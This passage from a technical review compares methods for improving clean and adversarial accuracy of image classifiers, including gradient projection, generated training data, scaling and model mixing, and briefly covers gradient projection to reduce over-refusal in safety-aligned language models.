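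The guarantee is also weaker in practice, because Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes plain gradient steps, but they train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. For example, a projected gradient of (4, −2) is at right angles to a safety gradient of (1, 2). If AdamW divides the two entries by 4 and 2, the result is (1, −1), which is no longer at right angles to the safety gradient, and a step against it raises the safety loss.

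### Harmless requests that look harmful

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, use gradient projection to reduce excessive refusal. They train on 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 plainly harmless requests with answers, and 100 harmless but risky-sounding requests with answers. The gradients of the harmful examples lie mostly in a few shared directions. Chen and colleagues remove the ten strongest of these directions from the gradients of the risky-sounding examples and leave the other gradients unchanged.

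Weakening the examples that teach the model to answer can help, because part of such an example's gradient can favour refusal. Suppose a step along one shared direction lowers the loss for refusing a risky-sounding request by 3 and the loss for answering it by 1. Both replies become more likely, but refusal gains more. If the example's gradient includes this direction, training on the correct answer strengthens refusal relative to answering, and removing the direction helps. If a step along it made refusal less likely instead, removing it would discard a useful correction.

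The table gives the share of harmless requests that the models answered in a hard version of OR-Bench.

| Model | Before training (%) | Mixed training (%) | Mixed training with projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.5 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 |

Projection added 6 to 11 points on OR-Bench, while safety scores on two sets of harmful requests changed by 1 point or less. For the Llama models, however, the mixed data alone had already added about 39 points. Some of the training examples came from OR-Bench, but the smaller Llama model also improved on OKTest, which contributed none. It answered 76.0% of the harmless requests in OKTest before training, 92.3% after mixed training and 94.0% with projection.

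## How do these gains compare with those from more data, larger models or two models combined?

On image classifiers, combining the clean and adversarial gradients usually improves accuracy by at most one or two points over a good baseline. For example, AT-GP adds 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. More training images and larger networks have brought much bigger improvements, and combining two networks can recover more clean accuracy.

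### The most robust models

The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the usual budget of 8/255 has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It is a WRN-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with roughly 365 million weights, over 30 times as many as a ResNet-18. It was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, including 300 million distinct images from an image generator. By comparison, Jiang and Singh's ResNet-18 is trained on 4 million attacked images over 80 epochs.

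This network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. A variant adds MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. The variant scores higher under standard AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers the figure to 73.10%.

On ImageNet, at 4/255, a large shifted-window transformer (Swin-L) with MeanSparse ranks first in Bunzel's comparison, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Swin-L has about 200 million weights. Of the 30 ImageNet models, 29 trained without additional images. The 62.12% comes from standard AutoAttack, so it may be slightly too high. RobustBench reports that on CIFAR-100, an adapted attack lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%.

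### More training images

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* trained WRN-70-16 networks with and without extra photographs from outside CIFAR-10. On RobustBench, the network trained without them has 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. The one trained with them has 91.10% and 65.87%, gains of 5.8 and 8.7 points.

Generated images can provide much of the same benefit. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images. For CIFAR-10, this model was trained only on the dataset's own training images. Each epoch of adversarial training took no longer than before because it still contained 50,000 images, of which 35,000 or 40,000 were generated.

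The most closely matched comparison is on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with a WRN-28-10 and the same batch size and number of epochs. A million generated images raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and AutoAttack accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Training the generator on the full ImageNet instead raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%. Most of that larger gain therefore came from photographs outside TinyImageNet, which the classifier never saw directly.

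The quality of the generated images also matters. A WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from an older generator had 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. With the same number of images from a newer generator and almost the same training set-up, Wang and colleagues reached 91.43% and 63.96%.

Increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 50 million raised a WRN-70-16's clean accuracy from 91.98% to 93.25% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 65.54% to 70.69%. Those gains are about 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the images, close to what AT-GP gains on a ResNet-18. But training with the larger dataset also ran for five times as many epochs, so the extra images alone probably contributed less.

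These images recover much of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. With 20 million of them, a WRN-28-10 has 92.44% clean accuracy, compared with 94.78% for the naturally trained WRN-28-10 on RobustBench. This comparison may slightly understate the remaining gap, because natural training might also benefit from additional images.

### Larger networks

RobustBench includes four networks from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), each trained with a million generated images. Comparing them shows how much a larger network helps when the amount of data stays the same.

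| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53 | 56.66 |
| WRN-28-10 | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| WRN-70-16 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| WRN-106-16 | 88.50 | 64.58 |

The first two increases in model size together add 5.0 points of clean accuracy and 7.5 points of robust accuracy. The last increase adds almost nothing, which suggests that a million images are too few for the largest network.

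*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examines how to divide computing power between network size and training data. The researchers trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on different numbers of generated images and fitted formulas to the resulting losses. Under these formulas, the best use of 100 times as much computing power with the lowest-quality images is a network about 29 times as large and 3.5 times as many images. With much better images, it is a network about 13 times as large and about 7 times as many images.

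They also found that the earlier record holder, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. This was 0.9 points higher than the WRN-70-16, though clean accuracy was 0.1 points lower.

However, the fitted formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with scaling, and that matching human performance would require about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. 25,000 of the processors used to train large AI models would need roughly 3,000 years to perform them.

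*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that a tenfold larger network lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13.4% on average, while ten times more data lowered it by 3.2%. The tests used image corruptions and attacks without access to gradients, so these figures don't carry over to AutoAttack.

### A recent method with the same data and network

*Robust Alignment*, from 2026, tries to improve both clean and robust accuracy without extra data. It begins with training images that the network labels correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it mislabel. Changing the strength of the training attack on these images affected clean accuracy but barely affected robust accuracy.

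One reason may be that such images are rare. In *MMA Training*, the accuracy of a network trained at 8/255 fell by about 17 points as the attack budget rose from zero to 4/255. If it fell at an even rate, only 3 or 4% of the images would become misclassified within the first 0.8/255.

The resulting method, RAAT, makes two changes to adversarial training:

- It attacks images near the decision boundary with only a tenth of the budget.
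- It makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image, attacks both and blends them. The prediction for the blend should match the blend of the predictions for the two unattacked copies.

Unlike logit pairing, RAAT is meant to let the network's internal features shift in proportion to the attack, as long as the label stays the same.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. With a WRN-28-10, clean accuracy rose by 0.05 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.80. An earlier method, which trains the model to make matching predictions on two attacked copies of an image, had already reached 83.42% and 47.72% with the ResNet-18. RAAT's advantage over that method is within the spread between runs.

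The researchers also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method that averages weights. With a PreActResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. These gains are similar in size to AT-GP's, but more convincing because the baseline is stronger.

### Two learners, one finished network

Separate networks can also learn the natural and adversarial tasks. In *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020) trained a natural network on clean images and, alongside it, a robust network on attacked copies of them. Each network learned from the correct labels and from the other's predictions. They kept only the robust network, so prediction takes no more computation than usual.

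On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 had 68.2% clean accuracy and 44.3% under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of only 2/255, compared with 65.7% and 42.4% for ordinary adversarial training. The Swin-L above does better on both measures at twice that budget and under AutoAttack, though it is a much larger network. On CIFAR-10, under 1,000 PGD steps, the method was 1.5 points more robust than TRADES with a ResNet-18 but 0.2 points less robust with a WRN-28-10.

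Generalist, which Wang and Wang introduced in 2023, merges the weights of two learners, one trained naturally and one adversarially. In its successor, *Generalist++*, merging raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 4.8 points. The method has to train a second network, but this takes little compute because natural training needs no attacks. The result is a single network, so AutoAttack tests the whole system.

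Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War No More*, instead merge weights after training. They combine the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights of a pre-trained vision-language model, which connects images with text. These changes resemble AT-GP's natural and adversarial updates, but cover a whole training run instead of an epoch. The method uses masks to limit interference between the two goals, and users can change the balance between them without retraining.

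### Mixing the outputs of two finished networks

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, leave both networks as they are and average their probabilities. If the natural network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the robust network gives it $q_k$, the combined classifier uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_k + \alpha\,q_k$$

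This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. For example, a robust network might misclassify a clean image by giving the correct class a probability of 0.3 and another class 0.4. If the natural network gives these classes 0.95 and 0.03, the mixture with α = 0.75 gives them 0.46 and 0.31, and so classifies the image correctly.

Now suppose an attack fools the natural network completely, so that it gives a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture is still right if the robust network's lead for the correct class is more than

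$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which is one third when α is 0.75. Robust probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 are enough.

Adaptive smoothing adds a small mixing network that sets α for each image based on signs of an attack. An attacker can try to fool this network too, so Bai and colleagues tested the whole system with AutoAttack and with attacks adapted to it. They found the mixing network robust to the kinds of attack it had trained on, but this doesn't show whether it would be robust to new kinds.

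On CIFAR-10, the system has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2.0 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, and its robust accuracy is 2.6 points lower. Choosing at random between a natural network and a robust one would give only about 48% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, even if the natural network matched the 99.5% clean accuracy of the best one in Bunzel's comparison.

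The trade-off is more favourable on CIFAR-100, where natural and robust networks differ more in clean accuracy. Compared with Wang and colleagues' network, adaptive smoothing raises clean accuracy from 75.22% to 85.21% but lowers robust accuracy from 42.67% to 38.72%.

MixedNUTS, a later method that needs no additional training, has 95.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.71% under an adapted AutoAttack. It matches adaptive smoothing on clean images and is 1.7 points more robust. Both methods run two large networks for every prediction. They can also use a natural network pre-trained on large outside datasets, an advantage that most of the single networks here lack.

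### The results side by side

All results in the next table are for CIFAR-10 with l∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack where RobustBench lists one. Training schedules, networks (second column) and extra images (third column) differ between papers.

| Method | Network | Extra images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
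| Adversarial training (Jiang and Singh) | ResNet-18 | none | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| AT-GP | ResNet-18 | none | 84.5 | 48.3 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.8 | ResNet-18 | none | 86.6 | 35.2 |
| RAAT | ResNet-18 | none | 83.7 | 47.9 |
| Merged weights (*Generalist++*) | ResNet-18 | none | 89.1 | 46.1 |
| ReBAT with RAAT | PreActResNet-18 | none | 82.8 | 51.7 |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | PreActResNet-18 | 1 million generated | 83.5 | 56.7 |
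| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.3 | 54.0 |
| TRADES with AWP | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| Adaptive smoothing | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated, for the robust network | 95.2 | 68.1 |
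| MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated, for the robust network | 95.2 | 69.7 |

Among the ResNet-18 rows, merged weights stand out for clean accuracy. The two PreActResNet-18 rows are more informative about robustness. The network trained with a million generated images is 5 points more robust than the best one without them, and slightly more accurate on clean images.

### Would projection still help with generated images?

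Jiang and Singh tested AT-GP on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, and RobustBench has no entry for AT-GP, CA-AT or ExGrad. It is therefore still unknown whether projection improves a network trained on millions of generated images.

Jiang and Singh's theory predicts that projection helps less when there are more training images, because the additional images already reduce the noise that projection removes. With their measured values, and if τ²B stays the same, projection with β = ½ stops helping once the number of independent images triples. With 20 times as many images, even the best β, about 0.05, would reduce the error by only 5%.

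But generated images are not independent, because the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs. A million of them probably remove less noise than a million new photographs would, so projection might still help.

The strongest recipes already contain some of what AT-GP offers. Wang and colleagues and the WRN-94-16's developers both used TRADES, which includes the clean loss, and averaged the network's weights during training.

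A good test would add projection to Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained with a million generated images, and try several values of β. Five runs of that network gave 91.12 ± 0.15% clean and 63.35 ± 0.12% robust accuracy, so a gain of half a point should be detectable.
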